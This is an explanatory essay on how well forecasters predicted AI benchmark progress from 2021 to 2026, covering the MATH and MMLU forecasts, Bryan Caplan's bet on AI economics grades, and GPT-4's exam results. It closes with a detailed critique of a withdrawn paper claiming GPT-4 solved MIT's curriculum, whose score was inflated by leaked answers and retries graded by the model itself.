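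Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a respected group of forecasters, about $2,500 for a separate forecast of MATH in 2026. The group used software with no such limits, and Minerva's 2022 score was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026. This is Steinhardt's best evidence for calling the progress surprising. His claim that most machine-learning researchers would have done worse than the contest's forecasters is weaker, because nobody had recorded the researchers' predictions. He relied on his own expectations and on anecdotes, such as one about a person who had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

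### The second year

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, and this time the results were much less surprising. The best MATH score by the forecast date was 69.6%, from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained further on mathematics. That score fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and GPT-4's 86.4% on MMLU fell at the 66th. Metaculus forecasters did slightly better than he did.

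Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH and badly on MMLU. Their median forecast for MMLU in the summer of 2022 was 72.5%, though Steinhardt estimated that combining the methods of two existing models would already have given about 74%. A few weeks earlier they had seen the top MMLU score exceed their forecast by ten points, and they still predicted a further rise of only five. One person who took part in such contests skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score for many months before the public did, so the forecasters were at least partly estimating a number that already existed.

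By August 2023, another paper had reported 84.3% on MATH by letting GPT-4 write and run computer code. People disagreed about whether that counted. The competitions that supplied most of the problems ban calculators, and a short program can try a thousand candidate answers and keep the one that works. But one reader found no such ban in the text of Metaculus's question. Allowing code made a difference of almost 15 points, which was larger than the forecasting error on MMLU in 2022.

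### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. It mainly covered threats such as nuclear war and pandemics, but it included questions about AI benchmarks in 2024. FRI recruited 169 people, some of them experts in the relevant fields and the rest superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions in earlier tournaments. According to FRI's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants went through four stages and could earn rewards for explaining their reasoning as well as for accuracy. The forecasts were final on 31 October.

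The timing allowed participants to learn from Minerva. In their first forecasts, from around July, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance of a MATH score above 55% in 2024, because most had missed the Minerva result. They later raised their forecasts, and one participant cited Steinhardt's contest in their notes as a warning not to underestimate progress.

They underestimated it anyway. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had put on what actually happened:

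| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

For the MATH result, which counts as an outcome of 1, the two groups get these Brier scores:

$$\text{superforecasters: }(0.093-1)^2\approx 0.82 \qquad \text{experts: }(0.214-1)^2\approx 0.62$$

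A perfect score is zero and a 50% forecast scores 0.25, so both groups would have done better on this one event by answering 50%. That comparison is a little unfair, because it treats the result as a yes-or-no event, while participants had spread their probability over a range of possible scores, leaving less for any one. Comparing the two groups is more informative. Experts gave the true result more than twice the probability that superforecasters did on MATH, and more than three times the probability on MMLU.

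However, the four misses aren't independent, since one mistake about how fast language models would improve could produce all of them. By mid-2025 FRI could score 38 questions, and it found that the superforecasters were about as accurate as the other group across the full set. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, such as machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so they did not consistently underestimate technological progress.

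The experts who finished were also an unusual group. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* put the drop-out rate at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. Some participants said there that the tournament took more effort than they expected, and one had needed about 90 minutes for a single forecast about pandemics. The experts who stayed for all four months may have known more about the questions than those who left, or may just have cared more about AI.

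### A question that would not close

One of the oldest forecasting questions about MMLU is Metaculus' *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions across diverse fields* (question 5276), which opened on 28 September 2020, the month the MMLU paper came out. It asks for a date and was still open five years later. Forecasters can change their answers until the end of 2040.

In early July 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus was 28 July 2025. In late August it was 18 August 2025, which had already passed, and in November it was 5 January 2026. The median moved later at roughly the rate that time passed, or a little faster, so it stayed close to the present. This may be partly because few people were paying attention, as only about 90 had ever made a forecast. Over the same months, the probability of a date after 2039 rose from about 1% to 6.3%.

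"Competency" could mean a high average or a minimum score in every subject, so GPT-4's average of 86.4% in March 2023 did not settle the question. A minimum in every subject is hard to reach because a copying error left wrong answers in the virology key. In 2024 the best models scored about 60% in virology against the original key, and further progress in the subject would not raise that score much. A commenter on a proposed bet about MMLU predicted that no system would exceed 80% in every subject even by 2030, because some subjects had too little data to learn from. His prediction may prove correct because of the error in the virology key.

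In March 2023 Metaculus asked when a Chinese organisation would beat GPT-4 on MMLU, but it annulled the question in September 2025. So a numerical target does not guarantee that a forecast will be scored. Forecasts of the best published result on a fixed date, such as 30 June, were easier to score because there is always a best result to compare them with.

### Why the forecasts were late

Forecasters had little data. At the time of Steinhardt's contest, the only published MATH scores were from GPT-2 and GPT-3, and nearly all were below 10%. Trends among small models could also be misleading about larger ones. On MMLU, the three smaller versions of GPT-3 scored about the same, but the largest scored 18 points higher.

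Forecasters also left little room for new methods. Minerva differed from the models in the MATH paper in more than size. Google took one of its existing language models, trained it on a large amount of technical text containing mathematics, had it write out its solutions step by step, and used the most common final answer from many attempts.

Hendrycks and colleagues found in 2021 that models did worse when they wrote out a solution before answering than when they answered directly, because they made mistakes in the working and then relied on them. A forecaster who read the paper carefully would have had reason to rule out step-by-step answers, which soon became the standard method. Larger models made fewer such mistakes, so the working began to help.

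The same paper, however, contained evidence that training on technical text helps. The researchers had assembled a collection of school exercises and millions of computer-generated problems. A model with 0.1 billion parameters trained on this collection did about as well as a model 130 times larger that had not been trained on it. This effect was much larger than any in the trend line, and the training cost very little. A forecaster could reasonably have asked what would happen when a large company did the same with a large model.

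Methods continued to matter in the second year. Steinhardt guessed that about eight points of the rise to 69.6% came from an extra round of training that OpenAI had intended only to teach formatting. In that round, the researchers had the model write solutions to practice problems, then trained it on the ones that reached the right answer. Steinhardt had foreseen most of the sources of improvement but had expected only some of them to work out, and nearly all of them did.

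A simpler way to get a better forecast was to look at progress on other benchmarks. Hendrycks and colleagues had pointed out in 2020 that models reached human level on two well-known language tests, GLUE and SuperGLUE, within about a year of each one's release. A reader of Steinhardt's post mentioned another benchmark, Lambada, on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% in a year, almost exactly as later happened on MATH. The same reader thought that even a score of 80% on MATH should have had a probability above 5%. He admitted that this was hindsight, but the results on the other benchmarks were already available in 2021.

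Forecasting from past benchmarks would not have worked in every case. Results on the altered CIFAR-10 images were below the forecast. People also tend to stop discussing benchmarks on which nobody makes progress, so the well-known cases are probably the ones where progress was fast.

### Forecasts that were too high

There is some evidence that forecasters overcorrected after a year or two of forecasts that were too low. For the MATH score of June 2023, Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* shows a median of 76.3% and a middle range from 70.7% to 79.5%. The result was 69.6%, just below that range and a small miss compared with the one in 2022. By March 2025, the median for the last date in that series had reached 97.2%. Hypermind's forecasters had expected 52% for June 2025.

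Before 2022, AI forecasts didn't all miss in the same direction. A July 2021 review of 64 resolved AI questions found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. The review is cited in a study of Metaculus on the website of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The large underestimates came from a short period in which language models suddenly got much better at academic questions.

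Forecasts about Humanity's Last Exam are a useful test of whether people now expect too much of AI. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built the exam as a much harder successor to tests like MMLU. It has 3,000 questions, about a tenth of them with images, written by nearly 1,000 specialists. In April 2025, a small play-money market, *Before what year will AI achieve 85% or higher score*, gave an 18% chance that AI would score at least 85% before January 2026 and a 30% chance that it would first do so during 2026.

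By January 2026, no published score was close to 85%. The market had put the chance of reaching that score by then at 18%, so its Brier score for the first date is $(0.18-0)^2$, or about 0.03. There was no significant overestimate, at least in that year. The market had only eleven traders and used no real money, so it is weak evidence about forecasters in general, but it does show that people had not started to expect AI to pass every hard exam within months.

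A better-documented survey supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for 2025 on benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate. Respondents were largely junior AI professionals, and nearly all of them expected human-level AI by 2040, so they were unlikely to repeat the superforecasters' mistake. It is hard to tell whether forecasting had improved or the survey had attracted people who already expected fast progress.

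### From a multiple-choice score to a course grade

It is tempting to read 86.4% on MMLU as a high B. Part of that score comes from guessing, however. If a system knows a fraction $k$ of the answers and picks one of the four options at random for the rest, its score will be $s=k+(1-k)/4$, so

$$k=\frac{s-0.25}{0.75}$$

By this formula, GPT-3's score of 43.9% corresponds to answering about 25% of the questions without guessing, the June 2022 score of 67.5% to about 57%, and GPT-4's 86.4% to about 82%. These figures are approximate because real systems can often rule out one or two options. The correction for guessing matters more near a pass mark than near the top. A score of 60% would pass in many courses, but a system can reach it by answering only about 47% of the questions without guessing.

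The average over 57 subjects is also a poor guide to performance in any one course. GPT-3 in effect made up for a low score in chemistry with a higher one in foreign policy, which a chemistry student can't do. The subject scores are more relevant but less precise. On a 100-question test, chance alone moves the score of a model with a true ability of 80% by about four points either way. Gema and colleagues also found faults in more than a fifth of the college chemistry questions they checked.

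Suppose a system would reliably score 86.4% on a multiple-choice final in Statistics 101, the invented course with a pass mark of 60 points. The final is worth 40 points, so the system would earn about 35. It would need another 25 from the problem sets, the lab and the project, and MMLU has no comparable tasks. MMLU questions are independent of one another, while a project takes weeks and an early mistake can spoil the rest.

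MATH is closer to a problem set, since the system has to find the answer without multiple-choice options. But its scoring program gives full credit for a correct answer reached by a faulty argument, for which a human marker would usually take marks off. The problems also come from school competitions, which reward clever shortcuts more than the methods taught in a particular lecture course. Forecasters couldn't tell whether a system could pass a university course until someone gave it the course's own exams and assignments, which researchers began to do on a large scale in 2023.

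## 2023: a bet settled on an economics midterm

In January 2023 Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, gave ChatGPT the midterm from his labour economics course. His friend Alex Tabarrok had assured him that AI could already beat most of their students at economics. ChatGPT scored 31 out of 100, a D, which was even worse than Caplan had expected.

Within weeks, Caplan bet $500 that AI would still not be getting consistent As on his exams six years later. Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies AI trends, took the other side. Barnett wins if, by 30 January 2029, an AI gets an A or A− on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms. *AI Bet!* (Caplan, 2023) gives the full terms.

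### The terms

Barnett chooses the AI. It gets one attempt at each exam, and Caplan marks its answers on the same scale as his students'. If Barnett thinks an exam was flawed or the marking unfair, he can appeal to Tabarrok or another economist whom both accept. The referee can throw out an exam and replace it with the previous midterm, but the bet is cancelled if more than four are thrown out. Tabarrok was a slightly odd choice of referee, since his claim about AI had prompted the bet.

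The terms don't specify a prompt, only that someone will instruct the AI to take the exams. They also don't specify whether the AI may use web search or lecture notes, or whether Barnett may pick a system trained on Caplan's old papers. Caplan does not have to mark blind. He also writes the exams, so he could fill them with questions that AI systems get wrong, although his students would have to answer them too.

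Barnett paid his $500 in advance, and Caplan keeps it if Caplan wins. If Barnett wins, Caplan owes him $500, presumably in addition to refunding the prepayment, because otherwise Barnett would only get his own money back.

Five As out of six is a demanding standard. If a system has a probability $p$ of getting an A on each exam, and the results are independent, Barnett's chance of winning is

$$6p^5(1-p)+p^6$$

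That comes to 89% for a system with a 90% chance of an A on each exam, 66% at 80%, and 11% at 50%. Caplan later wrote that an even mix of As and Bs by 2029 would not have surprised him. He could therefore expect AI to improve a great deal and still think he had about an 89% chance of winning. His actual chance would be somewhat lower, because one professor's exams resemble each other, so a system that does well on one will probably do well on the rest.

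### Base rates against trends

Caplan argued from base rates, or how often similar things have happened before. He estimated that "at least 95%" of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver. He also thought that people exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about, and that enthusiasm for AI looked like mass hysteria. ChatGPT's D was consistent with these views and made him suspect that enthusiasts were showing off only the best output.

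Barnett drew the opposite conclusion from the D. He wrote in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* that ten years earlier, an AI usually couldn't give a coherent answer to an economics question, let alone a correct one. He thought reaching a D within a decade was remarkable progress, and he saw no reason for it to stop. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, compared Caplan to someone who is unimpressed by a chess-playing horse because it wins only three games out of ten. Caplan granted that a D was impressive "in some sense" but said he couldn't get excited about it yet.

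Caplan and Barnett mostly agreed about what ChatGPT could do in January 2023. Caplan was judging how capable it was, while Barnett was judging how fast it was improving, which matters much more for a bet with six years to run. But Barnett's argument didn't include a date for the first A either.

### GPT-4 takes the same exam

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Barnett immediately gave it the labour economics midterm. He tried to copy Caplan's strict marking and gave it 66 out of 100, above the 60 needed for an A. Caplan then marked a separate set of GPT-4 answers that a reader, Collin Gray, had obtained for him. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, he gave them 73, which would have been the fourth-highest score in the class.

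| Question | Full marks | Caplan's marking | Barnett's marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackouts and labour demand | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Paul Krugman on productivity and jobs | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Licensing car mechanics | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Steven Landsburg on open borders | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Education and credit markets | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| IQ and the return to college | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Inflation and the minimum wage | 20 | 17 | 8 |
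| Immigration and productivity | 20 | 15 | 9 |
| Total | 100 | 73 | 66 |

The totals are seven points apart, but the scores on individual questions differ by 31 points altogether. GPT-4 wrote different answers each time, so part of the difference comes from the model and part from the markers. On the minimum wage, both answers confused a change in demand with a change in the quantity demanded. Caplan took off three points for this, while Barnett took off twelve, partly because the answer he marked also played down the gain in employment.

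Neither man marked blind, but each had a reason to give a different score from the one he gave. Caplan stood to lose money and his unbroken record of winning bets if the score was high, yet he gave the higher score. Barnett gave the lower one, even though he would gain from a high score. This makes the A more believable than if only one of them had marked the exam.

The question about education and credit markets shows how much an answer could vary between runs. Students had to judge the claim that evidence of severe credit market imperfections, but not of severe externalities, would make a selfish person keener to stay in education. Credit market imperfections mean that people who would benefit from a student loan can't get one, and externalities are effects on other people. Caplan's answer is "true". If many people can't borrow to study, the return on a degree stays higher than the return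 on ordinary investments, which is an extra reason to get one. Externalities wouldn't affect the decision because a selfish person doesn't care about effects on others.

In Caplan's set, GPT-4's answer was "false", on the grounds that the student would find it harder to get a loan and so would be less eager to continue. Caplan gave it 4 out of 10, since it got the part about externalities right. In Barnett's set, the answer was "true", because when loans are scarce fewer people can afford a degree, and those who get one face less competition for jobs. Barnett gave it full marks. The weaker answer is about the student's own loan rather than how other people's lack of loans affects wages. That mistake is understandable, since Caplan's key assumes that students already know how easily they can pay for their own education.

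The format may have lowered GPT-4's score here. It had to write "true" or "false" before explaining, so it gave a verdict before doing any of the reasoning. One of Caplan's readers suggested having it list the relevant points first and answer at the end.

Other features of the exam helped GPT-4. Two questions asked what a named economist had argued, and Caplan gave it full marks on both. If it had scored only its average from the other four true-or-false questions on these two, its total would have been 63.5, a narrow A. The minimum-wage question also asked for a labelled diagram. GPT-4 described one in words, and Caplan didn't deduct anything for the missing drawing.

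### A midterm from a new course

Caplan first attributed the A to contamination. He had written about the exam on his blog in January, and a model trained on that post could have repeated the answers without being able to solve the problems. Friends who knew the field assured him that GPT-4's training data didn't include anything so recent, but he wanted a better test.

Caplan then gave GPT-4 the midterm from Economic Problems and Public Policies, a course he was teaching for the first time. The course had no earlier exams, so GPT-4 could not have seen the answers to this midterm or to a similar one from a previous year. Caplan reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that it earned 74 out of 90, the highest score in the class, where an A started at 50. If memorised answers had produced the first A, the score should have fallen sharply.

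GPT-4 had probably still read some of Caplan's essays, and one question asked about an essay by title. But Caplan expects his students to know this material, and knowing it is different from having seen the exam. After these results he wrote, "AI enthusiasts have cried wolf for decades. GPT-4 is the wolf."

### Four points out of ninety

Steven Landsburg, the economist in Caplan's open-borders question, got a very different result from the same model. He used nine questions from recent final exams in his second-year course at the University of Rochester and marked each answer out of 10. ChatGPT scored zero. *GPT-4 Fails Economics* reports that GPT-4 scored 4 out of 90.

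In one of his questions, an apple and a pear have the same price, and you would enjoy them equally. A monopolist sells the apples, and a competitive industry sells the pears. Which should you buy if you care about the total gain to society? GPT-4 chose the pear, reasoning that competitive markets are efficient and monopolies are not. The correct answer is the apple. A monopolist charges more than it costs to produce one more apple, while competition pushes the price of a pear down to the cost of producing one more. Since the prices are equal, the apple must cost less to produce, so buying it uses fewer resources.

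On several of the questions, GPT-4 recalled a textbook point that was true in general but led to the wrong answer. In one, the government gives free coffee to 100 people who are queuing for cheap raspberries. Each cup costs the government $1, and the people value it at 75 cents. GPT-4 put the social cost at $25, the coffee's total cost minus its value to the people in the queue. Landsburg's answer is $100, because free coffee attracts more people to the queue until the extra waiting cancels out the benefit.

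Landsburg's own answer key contained an error. One question asks how many of a town's 20 families will leave if its grocery shops merge into a monopoly, and he originally answered four. He later corrected the monopoly price in his working from $4 to $7.50. At that price each family loses about $45 a month, more than any of them would have paid in rent, so all 20 should leave under the equations GPT-4 received. GPT-4 still deserved no marks, because it had the monopoly selling at cost and did not reach an answer.

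He gave no student scores for comparison, but 4 out of 90 would be a clear fail by almost any standard. GPT-4 had just come top of another professor's class in the same subject.

### A B in quantum computing

In April 2023 Aaronson gave GPT-4 his 2019 final exam from an honours course on quantum information, after checking that the exam had never been online. His teaching assistant Justin Yirka marked it as he would a student's, and GPT-4 scored 69, equivalent to a B. Aaronson's *GPT-4 gets a B on my quantum computing final exam!* gives the student average as 74.4, though many of the weaker students had already dropped the course.

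GPT-4 did best on true-or-false and conceptual questions and worst on calculations. When asked for the period of the powers of 2 modulo 105, it used a sensible method but calculated the remainder of 2¹² as 16. The correct remainder is 1, so the period is 12, not 24 as it answered.

The marking wasn't entirely reliable. Aaronson first announced a score of 73 and lowered it to 69 after readers noticed that GPT-4 had received full credit for a wrong calculation. Only the verdict counted on the true-or-false questions, so GPT-4 also received full credit for a correct verdict with an explanation about a different theorem. Under Caplan's rules, which give the explanation eight points out of ten, the same answer would have earned about two.

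### Newer models on hard papers

An accidental test at Brown University suggests that students with newer models can do very well on difficult economics exams. In March 2026, after a campus attack that wounded two of his students, Roberto Serrano gave his mathematical economics class a take-home midterm to be completed without books or other aids. Fortune (2026) reports that 40 of the 86 students who took it scored 100, and that the average was 96. In earlier years the average had been between 65 and 80, and Serrano had made this exam harder than usual. *No! You're saying students cheat?* reports that the average fell to 48 when students later took an exam in person.

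This is indirect evidence about the models, because nobody recorded which systems the students used, how many students used one, or how much they corrected the output. But it would be hard to get 40 perfect scores on such a paper with a system that reasoned the way GPT-4 did on Landsburg's questions.

Aaronson's own experience shows a similar change. An earlier model lost marks on the powers of 2, but in September 2025 he described getting help from GPT-5 with a research proof in quantum complexity theory (quoted in Willison, 2025). GPT-5's early suggestions were wrong, and it made a useful one after he had corrected it several times. He didn't think it could write a whole paper.

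Rerunning the 2023 exams would now be a poor test. Landsburg, Aaronson and Caplan all published their questions and answers, so contamination could explain a high score. The bet partly avoids this by using Caplan's six most recent midterms.

### Whether Caplan has conceded

Caplan did not concede when GPT-4 got its first A. He gave himself a 10–15% chance of winning "via luck", which corresponds to GPT-4's successors having about a 90% chance of an A on each exam. He also pointed out that inflation was reducing the real value of what he might have to repay, so waiting cost him nothing. Barnett wasn't ready to claim victory either, because he was unsure GPT-4 could get As on five of the six exams.

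In April 2023, Aaronson wrote that Caplan expected to have to concede but had not "formally" done so. Metaculus' *The Bryan Caplan Collection* (2024) still described him as unbeaten in March 2024, and quoted his promise to "admit defeat, pay promptly" whenever he loses. In October 2024, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will Bryan Caplan first announce that he lost a bet?* (2020) was January 2025.

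That date passed, and in July 2025 the play-money site Manifold still had an open market on the bet, with Caplan's chance of winning at 7%, according to the related questions on its page *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*. In April 2026, while announcing a different bet, against AI ending the world, Caplan acknowledged in *Bet On It* that AI had developed "much faster than most people expected" since 2017. He does not appear to have announced that he has conceded or paid the exam bet, and its terms allow him to wait until January 2029.

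### What one professor's marking can prove

Caplan's marking is good evidence that GPT-4 could meet the standard he set for his own students on two midterms. It is weaker evidence of GPT-4's ability in economics generally, because he partly rewarded agreement with his own views. One question in the public policy exam asked whether a charitable donor should fund an experiment with a universal basic income. GPT-4 said that the results could inform future policy. Caplan took off five of the 15 points, partly because it missed what he considered the experiment's real purpose, which was to convince supporters that the idea is misguided. A reader complained that he was deducting points for political disagreement.

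The car-mechanics question raises a similar problem. Caplan wrote in his answer key that licensing will "definitely" raise mechanics' wages because it reduces supply. GPT-4 answered that this wasn't guaranteed and lost most of the marks. A reader of Barnett's post defended GPT-4's answer, arguing that a licence that is easy to get might not reduce the number of mechanics. Examiners can reasonably expect students to know which simplifications the course makes, but then the score partly measures how well someone knows the course.

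These quirks mostly counted against GPT-4, so they don't undermine its As, but they make it risky to predict its grade with another professor. Grading scales also differ, since 69% was a B for Aaronson and would have been an A for Caplan. All of these were single exams, with no coursework.

### Where the base-rate argument failed

"Base rates have clearly failed me," Caplan wrote after the first A. One success doesn't refute his 95% figure, because that figure allows for one technology in twenty to deliver. He offered no count of technologies to support it, but how he used it was the more serious problem.

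A base rate is a starting point, and evidence about the particular case should then change it. If 95% of new technologies disappoint, the starting odds that one delivers are 1 to 19, and

$$\text{new odds}=\frac{1}{19}\times\frac{P(\text{evidence if it delivers})}{P(\text{evidence if it disappoints})}$$

Evidence that is 19 times as likely for a technology that delivers as for one that doesn't would bring the odds to even. Caplan had some strong evidence. Language models had gone from incoherent answers to a D in ten years, and the best score on the MATH benchmark had far exceeded forecasters' expectations in mid-2022. He paid more attention to how far ChatGPT fell short of the hype. One of his readers pointed out that someone who always predicts "no" will be right 95% of the time but will miss every important technology until it is obvious.

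He also used the wrong comparison group, because his base rate was about whether technologies live up to their promises and the bet was about exam scores. An AI system could disappoint investors and still get an A in labour economics. The speed of earlier progress on academic tests would have been a better guide, although it would not have predicted an A within three months. As with Minerva, the release date makes progress look more sudden than it was.

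Caplan's earlier record of 24 straight wins in public bets was little reason to trust the method. *Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, points out that people hear about some bets and not others, and that many people bet to make a point or for fun.

Caplan has since applied his scepticism to how quickly AI will change the economy, a question that suits it better. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, he compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to have their full effect. He has another bet with Barnett, described in *Explosive Growth Bet*, which Barnett wins if the world's economic output in any year before 2043 is more than 30% above its previous peak.

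## 2023: claims of passed exams and what checking found

Caplan, Landsburg and Aaronson published their exam questions, GPT-4's answers and the marks, which let readers catch some of the mistakes. Some better-known claims from the same period took more work to check, and several looked much weaker afterwards. People settle forecasts on claims like these, so their accuracy matters even though newer systems have long since replaced the ones involved. Under the rule for Steinhardt's contest, for instance, an MMLU score could count if a paper reported it by the deadline, even if nobody had checked it.

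### A perfect score on MIT's curriculum

On 15 June 2023 Iddo Drori, a computer scientist at Boston University, posted *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models* (Zhang, Florin and colleagues, 2023). His 14 co-authors included several professors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The paper tested whether a language model could "fulfill the graduation requirements" for an MIT degree in mathematics or in electrical engineering and computer science (EECS). It reported that GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, solved a third of the curriculum, and that GPT-4, with the right prompts, solved every question in the test set. This was a much bigger claim than an A on a midterm because it covered the written work of a whole programme.

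Zhang and colleagues described their collection as 4,550 questions from the problem sets, midterms and finals of 30 courses. Their course tables list 1,680 questions, which divide into 4,550 parts. The courses are all in mathematics and EECS, although MIT also requires every undergraduate to study physics, chemistry, biology and humanities. The collection includes 203 questions from Calculus I but only 10 from Computational Cognitive Science.

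The test set consisted of 288 randomly chosen questions, none of which included an image. That is fewer than ten questions per course on average, too few to show whether GPT-4 would pass any particular course.

GPT-4 then went through a chain of prompts. Each stage gave it another try at the questions it had not yet solved.

| Stage | What it added | Share solved so far |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | Only the question | 90% |
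| Examples | Similar questions with their solutions | 93% |
| Chain of thought | An instruction to reason step by step | 95% |
| Self-critique | GPT-4 looks for faults in its answer and tries again | 97% |
| Experts | GPT-4 answers in the role of various experts | 100% |

GPT-4 also graded the answers, comparing each with the official solution and scoring it from 0 to 5. Only a 5 counted as solved, and questions with lower scores went on to the next stage.

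The paper's other results gave some reason to doubt its marking. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4 a single prompt for each of 3,825 question parts, including some with images, and reported that it solved 88%. It scored 91% on open-ended questions and did worst on multiple-choice ones, at 81%, though these should be easier, if anything, because a student can guess. The multiple-choice questions may have been harder. But a lenient marker can also accept an open-ended answer that only sounds right, while a letter is easy to check against an answer key.

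Those results also covered just 27 of the 30 courses. For one of the 27, Signals, Systems and Inference, they included only one of 224 parts.

### What three students found

Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, three EECS students at MIT, came across the paper on 16 June, when it was already spreading quickly on Twitter. They were sceptical of the method within an hour and realised within two that the dataset was also suspect.

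They first noticed that a perfect score should have been impossible, because at least 10 of the 288 questions could not be answered from the information given. A system that got every other question right would have scored at most about 96.5%. 新智元's *GPT-4拿MIT满分遭质疑* (2023), a Chinese article that retells the critique, gives examples. One question was a variation on "problem 2", but problem 2 was missing. Another needed a live computer terminal, and a third item was a statement with no question in it.

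The students then looked at how GPT-4 could have done better than that and found that some of the answers had leaked through the examples in the prompt. For each test question, the researchers' software searched the collection for the three most similar questions and put them in the prompt with their solutions. This method is fair if the examples are different enough from the question. To check, the students wrote a script that found the longest run of characters a question shared with any of its examples and divided its length by that of the shorter text. Many questions were nearly the same as one of their examples, and some matched word for word, so the prompt already contained the solution.

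This was an easy mistake to make with such a collection. The test set contained 14 duplicates, some differing by only a few characters, and a search for similar questions will find a duplicate first. Splitting questions into parts probably made the problem worse, since the closest match to part (b) of a question is often part (a).

The third problem was the retries. According to the code, GPT-4 named three experts for each question. For each expert, it could answer three different prompts and then make two more attempts after criticising its work, which allowed up to 15 marked attempts per question. The marker compared every answer with the official solution, and the attempts for that expert stopped as soon as the marker approved one. One of the self-critique prompts described GPT-4's last answer as "incorrect", which was known only because the marker had compared it with the solution. The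 students compared this to someone with the answer sheet telling a student to keep trying until they got it right.

To see how much retries could matter, suppose a system knows nothing and picks randomly among four options. Its chance of being right at least once in 15 attempts is

$$1-\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^{15}\approx 98.7\%$$

About 16% of the test set was multiple choice. On open-ended questions, the marker might sometimes approve a wrong answer. If it did so 10% of the time, a system that was always wrong would still have about a 79% chance ($1-0.9^{15}$) of getting a question marked as solved in 15 independent attempts. Real attempts resemble each other, so the true effect would be smaller. But a few leaked answers and a few wrongly approved ones are enough to explain the rise from 97% to 100%.

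The students also found a bug in the code for the plain prompt. The function took an expert's name and then the question, but the code passed them in the reverse order. As a result, GPT-4 was told that it was the question and was asked to answer an expert's name.

Finally, the students reran the single-prompt test without the examples and retries. They and volunteers with PhD-level expertise marked the answers. Of the first 96, about 58% were correct and 32% incorrect, and the rest were either marked "mostly correct" or belonged to invalid questions. The students warned that they had not finished or double-checked the marking. With 96 questions, chance could move the result by about ten percentage points either way, but 58% is far below the 90% GPT-4 received when it graded its own answers.

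A score of 58% on MIT's homework and exams would have been impressive in 2023, and close to a pass in many courses. The students said only that this paper hadn't shown that a language model could pass MIT's courses, not that none could.

### The withdrawal

Drori withdrew the paper on 24 June, nine days after posting it. The notice cites a lack of permission to release the data or a model trained on it, and does not mention the errors.

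Three of the MIT professors on the paper, Armando Solar-Lezama, Tonio Buonassisi and Yoon Kim, issued a statement the same day. They said Drori had posted the paper "without the consent of many of his co-authors" and after hearing about problems that he should have fixed first, as quoted in Wccftech's *No, ChatGPT-4 can't get an MIT degree* (2023). Solar-Lezama also said Drori had assured him that MIT's instructors had agreed to the use of their course materials, when they had not, according to iSchools' *News Feature* (2023), which summarises a report in *The Chronicle of Higher Education*.

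The professors' statement ended, "And no, GPT-4 cannot get an MIT degree." That is true in that MIT would not have admitted it, but nobody had properly tested whether GPT-4 could do the written work, so a forecaster should have gone back to treating that as an open question. The perfect score would have counted for a forecasting question that closed between 15 and 24 June and accepted any published paper.

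GPT-4's real score on this material no longer matters much. By 2026, GPT-5.2 had scored full marks in mathematics on the University of Tokyo's entrance exam, and MIT had set up a committee to study how AI affects its teaching and assessment.

### An earlier claim of 81%

Drori had led a similar project on mathematics alone. *A Neural Network Solves, Explains, and Generates University Math Problems* (Drori, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reported that an AI system could solve 81% of the questions from university courses. An early draft had claimed perfect accuracy. The journal *PNAS* published the final version in August 2022.

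The researchers took 25 questions from each of seven courses, six at MIT and one at Columbia University, and left out any that needed an image or a proof. They included the Columbia course because its materials were not online, a sensible guard against contamination. For each question, Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code, wrote a program whose output was the answer. GPT-3, which answered in text, got only 18% right without examples.

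Codex solved 71% of the questions without examples. For each question it got wrong, the researchers added to the prompt the most similar question it had already solved, along with the program it had written. If the new program was still wrong, they added another example, up to about five. This raised the score to 81%, about 18 more of the 175 questions. A person might have to edit the remaining 19% before Codex could solve them.

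Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, pointed out that the system had to know an answer was wrong before it could try again. In *Limits of an AI program for solving college math problems* (2022), he thought it was probably using the answer key, which would be cheating "in the technical sense", though he blamed sloppiness, not dishonesty. He found the paper on the system unclear on this point, but its methods section does describe adding examples when the code "does not output the correct answer". Davis was right, so 71% is the safer figure.

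Even 71% would probably be too high as an exam grade. Davis pointed out that SymPy, a software package written by human programmers, did the mathematics. Codex translated the question into instructions for it. That is fine if the exam allows such software, but some of the answers ignored what the question asked for, and an instructor would give them few marks. One question asked students to find a derivative "using the definition of a derivative", which means working through a limit, but the program called SymPy's built-in function instead. Another question asked whether a series converges. The program's calculation did not show whether it did, but the program stated the correct answer anyway.

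Davis still considered the program impressive, because turning a question in English into working code is hard. He objected to the paper, which had 18 authors and had passed peer review at a leading journal. He warned about the answer key ten months before the MIT curriculum paper, which repeated the mistake with more retries.

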